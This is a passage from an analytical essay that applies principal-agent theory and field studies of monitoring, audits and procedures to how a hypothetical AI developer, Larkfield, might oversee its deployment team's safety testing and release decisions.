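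Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential and competes with the measured one for the agent's attention, the best contract of the simple kind they study is a fixed wage, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. The argument weakens if doing one task makes the other easier. The team may learn where else to look by running the prescribed tests, in which case rewarding the tests would also encourage the search.

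A penalty of 40 for skipping a test has the same effect as a bonus for running it. An inspector who checks only whether the team ran the tests could therefore lead the team to spend less time on everything else. To protect the unmeasured work, a reviewer has to read the safeguards report and ask what the team didn't try, which requires judgment and can't easily be turned into a checklist step.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a reason to use rules when work is hard to check. They argue that "constraints are substitutes for performance incentives", because a principal who can't measure a task can still restrict the activities that compete with it. Larkfield could forbid its safety testers to work on product features during a release. It could also split the job between one group that runs the prescribed tests under strong incentives and another that earns a fixed salary to search for new failures.

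### Control and expertise

A rule strict enough to control specialists may also stop them from using what they know. Bawn (1995), in *Political Control Versus Expertise*, argues that procedures designed to promote technical competence often let an agency drift from what legislators wanted, while those that promote political control yield little new technical information. According to Wikisum's *Political control versus expertise*, she attributes part of this to the signals an agency receives, since its procedures affect whether it listens mostly to industry, legislators or its own professionals.

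Suppose Larkfield has to decide 100 times whether a model has crossed the cyber threshold. A fixed pass mark gets 20 of these decisions wrong because it ignores things like faults in the test equipment. Specialists using their own judgment get 15 wrong, 5 because they misread the evidence and 10 because they lean towards launch, so Larkfield should prefer the specialists. But if their bonuses depend on launch dates and that lean causes 18 errors instead of 10, they get 23 wrong and the pass mark becomes the better choice.

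Oversight can ease this trade-off. If a review corrects half of the 10 decisions that leaned towards launch, the specialists' total falls from 15 to 10. But the reviewers must know enough to recognise such a decision. A board member who can't tell a biased reading of the evidence from an expert one will either approve everything or insist on the pass mark.

### Cases that the rule doesn't cover

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't change the obligation in every situation where a different one would be better. *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) studies why people write such contracts. It separates front-end costs, such as foreseeing what might happen and drafting the terms, from back-end costs, such as producing evidence after the agent has acted.

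Even very small front-end costs make the best contract coarse, meaning it distinguishes only a limited number of cases. Suppose Larkfield's rules divide testing effort into grades, and the team always does the least work that counts as the grade it promised. Splitting a grade in two lets Larkfield ask for something closer to what it wants. As grades get narrower, the benefit of another split shrinks with the cube of the width, while the drafting cost shrinks only with the square. If the benefit is 10 and the cost 1 at a width of 1, both are 0.01 at a width of 0.1, and splitting a grade narrower than that costs more than it gains.

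In this model, even large back-end costs don't make contracts coarse on their own, so making evidence easier to obtain doesn't remove the reason for vague rules. A developer with perfect logs would still write some rules in terms like "reasonable care" if drafting takes any effort. Higher stakes needn't make the rules more precise either, because the limit that Corrao and colleagues derive for the number of cases doesn't depend on how much is at stake. This may explain why billion-dollar contracts can be vague.

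They assume that an agent is "innocent until proven guilty", so the principal must prove a breach, and showing that she suffered a loss isn't enough. This assumption fits a court better than a company. Larkfield's chief executive can replace the head of the deployment team for thin testing, even if the testing met the letter of the rule. Her discretion extends oversight to conduct that a written rule can't define, but it could also make the team's position unpredictable if she uses it carelessly.

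Their model also assumes that the principal knows the full range of actions from the start. L4's unattended feature is a harder case, because the people who wrote Larkfield's rules hadn't thought of it. Adding a clause that requires approval for any change the rules don't cover would create more work for oversight, because someone would have to notice the change and judge whether it matters.

Larkfield could instead write a new rule after every surprise. Asimow (1994), in *On Pressing McNollgast to the Limits*, warns against a similar response in government. He fears that people who see procedures as a means of control will keep adding slow and costly ones, such as impact statements, hearings and outside reviews. He thinks an agency with broad discretion will usually solve a problem better and more cheaply than one constrained in advance.

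### When the checker sides with the team

Oversight also fails if the person who checks would rather protect the people being checked. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, describes a production engineer who samples a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to the owner. If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, she can give the engineer a fixed salary. He then has no reason to lie, and she learns as much as if she had taken the sample herself. If the engineer and the worker can trade favours in secret, they will choose the report that gives them the largest combined gain and share it. The engineer's reports become worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire him.

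Most of these favours won't involve money. A safety reviewer at Larkfield may hope to join the product team next year, or may need the deployment team's help with her own deadline. The team loses 40 if she reports a skip, so it would be willing to offer her favours worth up to that much. To outbid the team, Larkfield would have to pay her a bonus of twice what a catch is worth to it. Tirole points out that a principal can also tie the supervisor's pay to a visible outcome, but serious incidents are too rare to be a good measure of a single reviewer's work.

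As evidence, Tirole cites the sociologist Crozier's studies of two French public organisations, where foremen mostly sided with their employees and senior managers struggled to get accurate information from them. He thinks the risk of collusion helps to explain why organisations use outside consultants and move officials between posts. It also helps to explain why they come to rely on impersonal rules, since a supervisor with less discretion has less to offer employees in return for favours. The risk of collusion is therefore a reason to adopt standing procedures, though a weaker one when those procedures depend on the same supervisor's reports.

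*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a case in which the supervisor agrees not to monitor at all. At Larkfield, this would be harder to notice than a false report, because a reviewer who was merely overworked would also leave the queue unread. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* summarises work by the economist Rahman, who shows that a principal can keep a monitor honest by occasionally inducing a violation. To check whether the reviewer is honest and attentive, the chief executive could secretly ask an engineer to leave out a test and see whether anyone reports it.

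### Rules that their author can waive

The chief executive may break the rule herself. Suppose Larkfield forbids any launch without a finished test. If the team starts the test early, Larkfield loses 3 and the test finishes on time. If the team starts late, Larkfield must either wait, and lose 15, or launch untested, with an expected loss of 12. On launch day the chief executive prefers the smaller loss, so she waives the rule. The team expects this and never starts early. If she couldn't waive the rule, the team would start early and Larkfield would lose only 3.

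She makes the better choice on the day, but her freedom to make it leaves the company worse off. More inspections wouldn't help, because she already knows that the test isn't finished. Larkfield needs someone else to decide when to waive the rule, preferably someone who doesn't gain from launching on time. Larkfield could also have amendments take effect only from the next model, so that she can correct a bad rule but can't escape it under pressure.

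AI developers face this problem with their safety frameworks, which they write and can rewrite. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that developers define safety, evaluate themselves and interpret the results, and that competition puts pressure on their voluntary commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some developers had weakened commitments without clear justification. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether those developers had learned something or lowered their standards. The same analysis notes that Anthropic published extensive reasons when it removed its unilateral commitments to pause.

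Publishing the reasons for a change lets critics respond, but it doesn't prevent the change. Outsiders may also fail to notice that a rule has changed. *Silent Revision* (2026) argues that nobody can hold a developer to a standard that it can revise unnoticed. The European code requires signatories to give regulators each update, and California requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change their frameworks. If a developer's account of a revision is incomplete, readers may still have to compare the versions line by line to find out what changed.

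### The case against checking

If skipping a test would do less harm than an inspection costs, Larkfield should accept some skipping or drop the test. Close supervision may also weaken people's own motivation to work carefully, an effect economists have tested for in experiments.

Hoeppner and Kirchner (2016) object more broadly, in *Ex ante versus Ex post Governance*, that hindsight and self-serving bias distort monitoring after the fact so badly that principals would do better to align the agent's incentives in advance. Hindsight bias makes an event look more predictable once people know it happened. Suppose two Larkfield teams launch with the same ambiguous test result, and only one launch leads to a break-in. A reviewer who knows this may see a clear warning in the unlucky team's log and nothing unusual in the other's.

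Punishment based on outcomes may barely deter carelessness. Suppose a careless release leads to an incident 5% of the time and a careful one 2% of the time, and Larkfield imposes a penalty of 40 after every incident. The expected penalty is 2 for a careless team and 0.8 for a careful one. Carelessness raises the team's expected penalty by only 1.2, far less than the 10 it saves by skipping a test.

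However, this is mainly an argument about when to check. A reviewer who reads the log before launch can't know how the launch will turn out, so hindsight can't affect her judgment. Hoeppner and Kirchner prefer incentive contracts, but they acknowledge that these have difficulties too. A contract for a deployment team would have to reward something measurable, and the team could then neglect whatever the contract left out.

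### Where theory favours each control

The case for relying on a procedure is strongest when Larkfield can describe the right step in advance, a machine can verify it, and nobody who gains from the launch can override it. Requiring a second key to publish model weights comes close to meeting these conditions. Rules are also attractive where reviewers are likely to collude with the team or can't understand its work, as long as those reviewers don't supply the evidence the rule depends on.

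Ongoing oversight works better than standing procedures when good work leaves little record or when the product changes in ways nobody foresaw. L4's operation after launch meets both conditions. Reviewers need enough expertise to question the team, enough independence to report what they find, and the ability to act before harm becomes irreversible.

The prescribed capability tests are easy to specify but tempting to skip, so the inspection game supports combining a rule with random checks. Larkfield could fix the rate of checks in advance and require the board's consent to lower it. If the chief executive could cut the rate herself, she would be tempted to do so after a year without violations, when the checks would seem least necessary.

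## Experiments that changed monitoring and left the rules alone

The inspection game predicts that people will break a rule more often when nobody checks, but the size of the effect depends on how people behave. Researchers have measured it in workplaces where the checking changed but the rule stayed the same. In some studies, they assigned the change at random. Others were what economists call natural experiments, where the checking changed for an unrelated reason, such as an office move, and researchers compared the affected workplaces with similar ones elsewhere.

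At Larkfield, a study of this kind would compare a release gate alone with the same gate plus a weekly review, to show whether the gate fully substitutes for the review. To tell a partial substitute from a complement, researchers would also need to compare workplaces without the rule, some with checks and some without. The studies discussed here lacked that comparison.

### Lenders that lost their supervisors

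In September 1983, the regional office that supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in Texas, Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and New Mexico moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Thrifts took deposits and mostly lent the money to home buyers. The move was rushed and the relocation offers were meagre, so 37 of the supervision division's 48 staff resigned. This left two field supervisors to cover almost 500 thrifts, and supervision took at least two years to recover.

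Federally chartered thrifts in the Dallas district still faced the same capital requirements and investment limits as those elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, could therefore separate the effect of supervision from the effect of the rules. They compared about 170 of these thrifts with federally chartered thrifts elsewhere. In the year before the move, the share of assets in riskier property lending followed the same trend in both groups. After the move, that share rose by about 3.5 percentage points more in the Dallas district, after adjusting for local conditions and the thrifts' finances, and the gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The district's thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster.

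Laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had let thrifts make these investments up to certain limits, so a manager could add a lot of risk without breaking a rule. Even within those limits, supervisors had restrained managers by questioning the quality of their loans and contacting their boards. Similarly, a team can pass every test a release gate requires and still run a model carelessly.

Meanwhile, the thrifts' reports looked healthier. Their reported ratio of capital to assets rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points relative to thrifts elsewhere. Capital is a lender's cushion against losses, but the rise came from items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which regulators let thrifts count. Without these items, the ratio fell by about 1 percentage point, at a time when thrifts' regulatory capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets. Anyone who relied on the reported ratio would have missed the decline,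 so this is a good example of symbolic compliance.

At the start of 1986, the other eleven districts agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Enforcement actions surged, and the build-up of extra risk stopped. This reversal makes it less likely that something else about the region caused the extra risk. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which counts against the obvious alternative explanation, falling oil prices. Commercial banks in the Dallas district, which had different supervisors, showed no comparable rise in risk.

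Kandrac and Schlusche attribute about 24 additional failures to the loss of supervision, at a cost of some $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund. They call this calculation naive because it assumes that risk and failure were related in this district as they were in others. They also found that failed thrifts in the district were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have had too little capital a year before they closed. With fewer supervisors, managers took more risk and the authorities took longer to act on the results.

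The study can't show which part of the oversight mattered most. The thrift system employed examiners, who checked accounts for technical compliance, and supervisors, who could judge whether a loan was sound. Most of the supervisors left, but examinations also fell by 28%, and many shrank from several days to part of a day. The case therefore offers little evidence about how much a developer would lose by keeping the technical checks and dropping the judgment.

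### Staff who respond, and staff who don't

Most of the people in the thrift study were managers of whole companies. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) tested individual employees at telephone call centres by varying how closely the employer monitored them. Many employees cheated more when the monitoring weakened, which fits economists' frequent assumption that employees are "rational cheaters" who shirk whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. Many others didn't respond at all, and the difference was related to how well employees thought the employer treated them.

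A deployment team could have the same mixture. Suppose eight of Larkfield's ten testers work carefully whether or not anyone watches, and two cut corners when the reviews stop. Average care would still be high, but a release that depends on all ten tests would be much less safe, and the chief executive would find it hard to know which two testers to check.

In hospitals, fewer than half of caregivers consistently wash their hands before they interact with a patient, despite decades of guidelines, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. Staats, Dai and colleagues (2015), in *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*, followed 71 units in 42 hospitals for three and a half years. Caregivers wore badges that recorded when they used a sanitiser dispenser. Because the units activated the badges at different times, the researchers could distinguish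 the badges' effect from general trends.

Compliance jumped when monitoring began and kept improving for nearly two years. It then declined gradually, even though the badges still recorded every use. According to UCLA Anderson Review, dispenser use after three years had fallen back to its level in the first month of monitoring, which was still well above the level before monitoring began.

Nine units later stopped monitoring individuals, and their compliance fell below its original level. The size of the fall is uncertain because UCLA Anderson Review gives 35 uses per bed per day before the study and 28.4 after monitoring ended, but also gives 28.4 as the average just before monitoring began. In WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, Dai suggests that fear of penalties had replaced the caregivers' own motivation, so they had neither once the badges were gone. She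 adds that the data can't test this. The researchers didn't choose which units would stop, so the units that did may have been those whose managers had already lost interest in hand hygiene.

The decline before any badges were removed is more troubling for Larkfield. The badge system resembles L4's monitor in month four, which kept scoring conversations after the analysts had left. Staats and colleagues conclude that managers can't "monitor and forget". They inferred this from the timing, because they didn't vary how much attention managers paid to the data, but it fits a case in which people learn that a bad score has no consequences.

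Staats and colleagues also found that monitoring helped most in units where compliance was already higher. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that careful teams gain least from checks, and monitoring alone might do little for a team that ignores the rule.

### Checks on a published timetable

A check can also lose some of its effect if people know when it will happen. Under the US Clean Air Act, many sites measure particulate pollution only once every six days, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compares air quality around these sites on measured and unmeasured days, using satellite data from 2001 to 2013. The law applied every day, and nothing else that affects pollution is likely to follow a six-day cycle.

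Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on measured days than on unmeasured days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap disappeared when a monitoring site closed, and there was no gap at sites that measured daily. It exceeded 7% in counties where recent pollution had approached the legal limit and was almost zero where the air had been good.

An average of 1.6% suggests that most polluters didn't plan their work around the calendar, but a city's many factories and drivers can't easily act together. Local governments seem to have helped them do so, since across 346 cities and metropolitan areas they were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a measured day. A deployment team of ten people who share an office could coordinate much more easily. Larkfield should also expect the most evasion when a model is close to a threshold, because a bad result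 would then stop the launch. An average taken mostly over releases well within the threshold would hide this.

The agency chose a fixed cycle partly because a random schedule would have cost more to administer. It estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year on the six-day cycle and $41,000 with daily measurement, so six times as many readings cost about twice as much. Automatic logging may also let developers monitor deployment teams more often without a proportional rise in cost, provided that somebody reads the logs.

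### More audits and inspections

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken tested the effect of adding checks to village road projects in Indonesia. The sample was 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to J-PAL, a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes. Independent engineers estimated the prices and quantities of everything that went into each road. Olken subtracted their estimate of the cost from what the village claimed to have spent and counted the difference as missing money.

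*Monitoring Corruption* describes an experiment in which officials told randomly chosen villages that a government audit was certain, when the usual chance was 4%. The missing share of spending fell by about 8 percentage points, which was more than enough to make the audits cost-effective, according to the working-paper version. Every village had the same rules against theft, so the drop shows that the rules hadn't made audits redundant. But the audits also changed the form of some misconduct, as the people who ran audited projects gave more of the jobs to their relatives.

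Olken also encouraged villagers to take part in monitoring, which had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials. A labourer knows whether he has been paid and has a personal reason to complain, whereas stolen gravel costs each villager very little. This limits the fire alarms that McCubbins and Schwartz describe. L4's customers would quickly report a feature that stopped working, but few would notice, or lose anything, if the deployment team skipped a test.

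Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed this experiment and found that participation greatly reduced missing money in villages without an audit but had no effect in villages with one. They argue that villagers leave monitoring to auditors when the auditors are credible. The two kinds of oversight were therefore substitutes. If Larkfield brings in outside evaluators, its own safety staff may rerun fewer tests, and the company would then gain less than the evaluators' findings suggest.

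A single inspection can have lasting effects. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, studied California's workplace safety regulator, which randomly selected some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection. They matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 eligible ones that the regulator hadn't picked. Over the following years, the inspected workplaces' injury rate fell by 9.4% and their injury costs by 26%, relative to the comparison group. Some of the decline may be due to advice rather than fear, because inspectors show employers what to fix, such as an unguarded machine.

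However, extra inspections did much less to reduce air and water pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2018) reports a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, covering 960 industrial plants. The regulator doubled its inspections of a randomly chosen group of plants and had to spread the extra visits at random. These plants became only slightly more likely to comply with the pollution standards.

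Inspectors found fewer extreme polluters on the extra visits than on those targeted by officials. Duflo and colleagues estimate, from a model fitted to the experiment, that an inspection targeted by officials reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. They also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, so it could have targeted inspections even better.

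This complicates the case for random checks at Larkfield. In the inspection game, every release is equally likely to hide a skipped test, and random selection works well because the team can't predict it. But experienced safety staff may know that one product group is always late and keeps sparse logs. Larkfield could set a minimum number of random checks that nobody can lower and let the staff decide where to make the rest of their visits.

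### Who pays the auditor

Plants in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this arrangement for a randomly chosen group from 473 plants and left the pollution limits as they were. For this group, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

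Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the differences between plants.

Independent audits were required throughout, but before the reform they had mainly produced false reassurance. The experiment directly supports Tirole's worry about collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise. Because the reform combined several changes, the experiment can't show whether payment, random assignment or repeated measurements contributed most. A developer that copied only the common fund might get a smaller improvement, particularly if its evaluators still hoped to be invited back. Auditor independence is also an open question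 for AI developers, who often choose and pay the firms that assess them.

Experiments like this require researchers to have their own measurements to compare with the official ones, and Zou notes that this is rare in environmental regulation. Without the repeated measurements, the old system would have looked like a success, because the official ones showed nearly every plant just inside the limit.

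### How managers can undo monitoring

Government nurses in Udaipur district in Rajasthan, India, were often absent from their rural health centres. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, report an experiment in which a local charity recorded the nurses' attendance and the government agreed to punish the worst absentees. The nurses came to work much more often at first. After a few months, the local health administration began to accept a growing number of "exempt days", when nurses could be absent without penalty. Eighteen months after it started, the scheme no longer affected attendance.

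The charity still recorded attendance, and nurses were still required to come to work. But recorded absences stopped leading to penalties, because that depended on officials who didn't want to enforce them. An exempt day is an override, like permission to ship L4's update before the test has finished. If the head of the deployment team can grant such permissions, an increase in their number may be the first sign that a check is becoming less effective.

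Monitoring can also break down before it changes anything. *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Levin, Razon and colleagues, 2019) describes an intensive care unit that introduced bracelets and dispenser transmitters much like those in the larger hospital study. The system failed and the hospital removed it. Published studies of monitoring may overstate its average benefit if hospitals write up failures like this one less often than successes.

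### Control that lowers effort

Some economists object that people take control as a sign that their employer doesn't trust them, and respond by doing less. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Falk and Kosfeld tested this with students in a laboratory. One player, the agent, received 120 points and could pass any number of them to the other, the principal, who got two points for each one passed. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the choice free or require a minimum. In the version with a minimum of 10, agents passed about 23 points on average when the choice was free and about 17.5 when the principal imposed the minimum.

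The minimum stopped the most selfish agents from passing nothing, but other agents who would have given more cut back, and principals lost more from this than they gained from the minimum. When the minimum was 20, control no longer left principals worse off. Control can therefore do harm when it is too weak to make up for the giving it discourages.

Nobody in this experiment monitors anybody, though people often cite it as evidence against monitoring. The minimum is a control set in advance and enforced automatically, so it is much closer to a release gate than to a review. If skilled staff resent distrust, they can resent a compulsory checklist as easily as a visit from a colleague, so Larkfield couldn't avoid the problem by replacing its reviewers with rules.

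The field studies mostly show the opposite overall effect. Monitoring improved average behaviour in the hospitals and on the Indonesian roads, even if it reduced goodwill. Results from the nine hospital units suggest that a hidden harm might appear after a period of monitoring ends. If that pattern is real, a developer that introduces reviews for a year and then cancels them could end up with teams that are less careful than they were at the start.

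### From these workplaces to a deployment team

Hospital caregivers resemble a deployment team in some important ways. They are skilled, they mostly earn wages that don't depend on each act, and lives are at stake, yet they often skip hand washing, which takes seconds, and tiredness makes this worse. UCLA Anderson Review describes another study by the same researchers, of more than 4,000 caregivers, in which hand washing on entering a room fell from 43% at the start of a 12-hour shift to 35% at the end. Reading the morning queue at Larkfield is also repetitive work in which a single lapse rarely has consequences. Professional pride probably won't keep two analysts reading it carefully for a year if no manager asks what they found.

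The decision to release a model has more in common with the thrifts' lending. Thrift managers used judgment on unfamiliar products, and their choices brought growth well before losses. If Larkfield cut its reviewers, it would save their wages at once, while any extra harm might take a year to appear. The thrifts' owners had a particular reason to gamble, because deposit insurance covered losses that would otherwise have fallen on depositors. Larkfield has no such insurance, but it also doesn't bear all the losses from the break-ins that L4 makes possible.

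The effect sizes in these experiments don't carry over to deployment teams. A village official can steal money meant for a road, while an engineer who skips a test gains only a little time and less stress. Colleagues also see much more of a release than anyone sees of a nurse who walks past a dispenser without using it. But a small rise in carelessness could matter far more at Larkfield than in a hospital, because one release reaches every customer.

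The effect is hard to measure from inside a company because major releases are rare. The hospital researchers had data on more than 20 million occasions for hand washing, while a developer may have only ten major releases in three years. Suppose Larkfield's team makes a serious mistake in 10% of releases when someone reviews its work and in 20% when nobody does. Over ten releases, the chance of no serious mistake is about 35% with reviews and 11% without them. A clean record after the reviews stop would therefore be weak evidence that they were unnecessary.

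Larkfield could learn more from its smaller decisions. It ships 100 updates a year, and it could review a randomly chosen half of them for two years. The team shouldn't know beforehand which updates will be reviewed. Someone outside the team would later have to check both halves for skipped tests, as Olken's engineers did with the roads. Five skips among the 100 reviewed updates and 20 among the other 100 would be hard to attribute to chance. The result would apply to updates that Larkfield can withdraw. Larkfield couldn't run the same trial on publishing a model's weights, which might happen only once.

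## Long-run studies of procedures in agencies, firms and hospitals

A procedure that works in its first year may do little by its tenth. Few experiments last long enough to measure this, so researchers mostly have to study procedures that governments, companies and hospitals adopted for their own reasons. These studies cover more years and cases than most experiments, but nobody assigned the procedures at random. If careful companies adopt a safety code and others don't, the adopters' good record may be due to their care rather than the code.

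Working organisations are also usually overseen by an inspector, a regulator or a court, and that oversight may explain some of the good results attributed to a procedure. L4's release gate could look effective for years because one conscientious reviewer reads every report, and Larkfield might not discover how little the gate does by itself until she leaves.

### Procedures that favoured someone else

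McCubbins and colleagues argued that legislators can use procedures to tilt an agency towards the constituents they favour. Balla tested this in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, using a reform of how Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency had to announce its plans and invite comments, a procedure known as notice and comment. It responded more to the doctors who expected cuts than to those the reform was supposed to help. Balla cautions that Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways, so his result is stronger evidence against notice and comment as a means of control than against political control in general.

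The agency may have paid more attention to the losers because doctors who face a cut know what they stand to lose. If Larkfield invited comments before each release, product managers with a launch at risk would probably write the longest comments. The owners of networks that L4's users might attack wouldn't know there was anything to comment on.

Woods, in the journal *Regulation and Governance*, used a survey of state administrators to study three analyses that an agency may have to complete before it issues a rule: cost-benefit analysis, risk assessment and economic impact analysis. Where agencies had to do these analyses, administrators thought elected officials had less influence over the content of the rules, and the association was clearest for cost-benefit analysis. One plausible reason is that few politicians can argue with a technical analysis, so the specialists who write it gain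 influence. But the survey measured perceptions, and legislators may demand more analysis from agencies they already struggle to control.

L4's safeguards report could have a similar effect. As it gets longer and more technical, the chief executive will find it harder to disagree with the people who wrote it.

The survey and the study of a single reform show that a procedure can be followed exactly as written and still not serve the people who imposed it, but studies of these kinds are not enough to establish whether such effects grow or fade.

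### Hearings on top of the rules

In 2000, after failed Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths, Congress told the US road safety regulator to build a database of accident claims by mid-2002. In January 2002, the transport department's inspector general, its internal auditor, criticised the regulator for its lack of progress, and a House subcommittee did the same at a hearing in February. The regulator finished the first phase nine months later, and in 2004 it issued the first recall based on the new data.

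The hearing seems to have rescued a requirement that the regulator was neglecting. But Feinstein, who uses this example, also describes three other problems from the same audit that make the effect of congressional pressure less clear. Legislators complained at the same hearing that a rule on tyre-pressure warnings was late, but it was still unfinished in September 2004 because a court had thrown out the regulator's first version. The auditor had also asked for analysts to review one another's decisions on recalls, and the regulator responded without any pressure from Congress. Legislators ignored the regulator's cost overruns, which continued.

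To find out whether hearings help in general, Feinstein collected 14,431 criticisms, which he calls infractions, of federal agencies from 1991 to 2012. About four-fifths came from inspectors general, and the rest came from newspaper editorials and lists of management problems compiled by Congress's audit office. He sorted the infractions by agency and into 42 subjects, such as procurement or leniency towards a regulated industry. He counted an infraction as having had a hearing if a committee held one on the same agency and subject within 12 months. He counted it as recurring if the same agency and subject came up again in months 13 to 24.

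Committees choose what to investigate, and some problems are easier to fix than others, so simply comparing infractions that led to a hearing with those that didn't would be misleading. Feinstein therefore paired every infraction that led to a hearing with a similar one that didn't. Both had to concern the same subject and occur during the same two-year Congress. An algorithm then looked for the closest match on nine other factors, including how far the politics of the agency, the committee and Congress diverged, whether the agency was mainly a regulator, and how often newspapers had criticised it over the issue.

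Infractions recurred 40.9% of the time without a hearing and 33.3% of the time with one, a fall of 7.6 percentage points, or 18.5% in relative terms. Feinstein found no clear difference between periods when one party controlled both the presidency and the House and periods of divided control. For the most political subjects, the estimated fall was 14.6%, but those data are also consistent with no effect.

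Matching can balance only what a researcher can measure. Feinstein acknowledges that he had no data on which problems mattered to donors and interest groups, or which were a legislator's pet cause. He also had no direct measure of how hard each problem was to fix. Suppose easy problems recur 20% of the time and hard ones 60%, whatever Congress does. If two-thirds of the infractions with hearings were easy, compared with 48% of those without hearings, recurrence would be 33% in the first group and 41% in the second. Hearings would then look as effective as they do in Feinstein's data, even though they had no effect. A committee might well prefer easy problems, because its members can claim credit when the agency solves them.

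Feinstein's comparison could also err the other way and understate the benefit of hearings. As he points out, an agency may fix a problem because it fears a hearing, and the comparison would miss that. His categories are also broad, so an agency that corrects one procurement failure and then commits a different one is counted as having a recurrence. A problem can also appear fixed only because auditors stopped writing about it.

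All of these agencies already had to follow laws on how they make decisions, and inspectors general were already writing reports about most of the problems. If Feinstein's estimate is roughly right, neither the rules nor the reports made hearings redundant. At Larkfield, the equivalent would be to compare findings that the safety staff only file in a report with findings that the chief executive also raises in person with the head of the deployment team. Feinstein stopped counting at month 24, so his study can't show whether agencies relapsed in the third year.

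Congress doesn't hold hearings on every agency that is doing badly. A committee can call a hearing, but only Congress as a whole can pass a law to punish the agency, so a committee may leave a fault alone if it fears that Congress would respond with a law the committee opposes. Feinstein found that committees paid less attention to agencies whose politics differed from their own. McGrath reached nearly the opposite view in *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control*, using data on hearings from 1947 to 2006. He argues that committees trust their political allies and investigate an agency more as its views move away from theirs, provided they have the expertise to do so with little effort.

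These two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in both, a committee's politics affects which faults it examines. Larkfield's safety staff are in a similar position, since they can investigate the deployment team but only the chief executive can punish it. They might keep quiet about a skipped test if they expect her to respond by abolishing the test. Feinstein recommends giving several committees authority over the same agency, so that one committee's reluctance doesn't prevent an investigation. Larkfield could do the same by letting its internal auditors open an inquiry that the safety staff have declined to start.

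McGrath also criticises theorists of procedure for nearly assuming away the later checks that enforce limits set in advance. He concludes that oversight is often, though not always, necessary for Congress to control policy.

### The chemical industry's code

In 1989, US chemical companies began one of the longest trials of procedures without inspectors. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people a few years earlier. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls suggested most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's trade association responded with a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

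King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the association's roughly 180 members agreed to ten principles and six sets of rules, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The rules specified activities but not results. One required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a firm could comply by redesigning its production or by using less office paper. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and submitted the result with its chief executive's signature, but no outside verification was required. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the code.

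Some scholars expected the code to work anyway. They thought executives of lagging firms would be embarrassed in front of their peers at association meetings, managers would gradually come to share the code's values, and firms would learn useful techniques from one another. Many economists instead predicted that dirty firms would join to hide among clean ones, and that members would adopt the code on paper without following it.

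King and Lenox call the last of these outcomes symbolic adoption, which is the same thing as symbolic compliance. They note that a firm may fail to change out of naivety as well as deception. A manager who has put 100 practices in place may sincerely believe that her plants are cleaner, particularly if nobody measures what comes out of them. King and Lenox also warn that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen". Outsiders could previously learn something about a firm from how it chose to respond to criticism, but they lose that information once every member gives the same response.

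King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, but their estimates left room for doubt. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, reports that one of King and Lenox's models showed members reducing pollution more slowly than other firms, while another showed no clear difference. The first model did not correct for firms' choice to join. The second relied on the few plants whose membership changed, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

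Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In their simplest comparison, air pollution per employee, weighted by toxicity, fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000 among firms that had joined the code and by 2.6% a year among other firms. The code may not explain this difference, because members chose to join and may have differed from non-members in size, products and past pollution.

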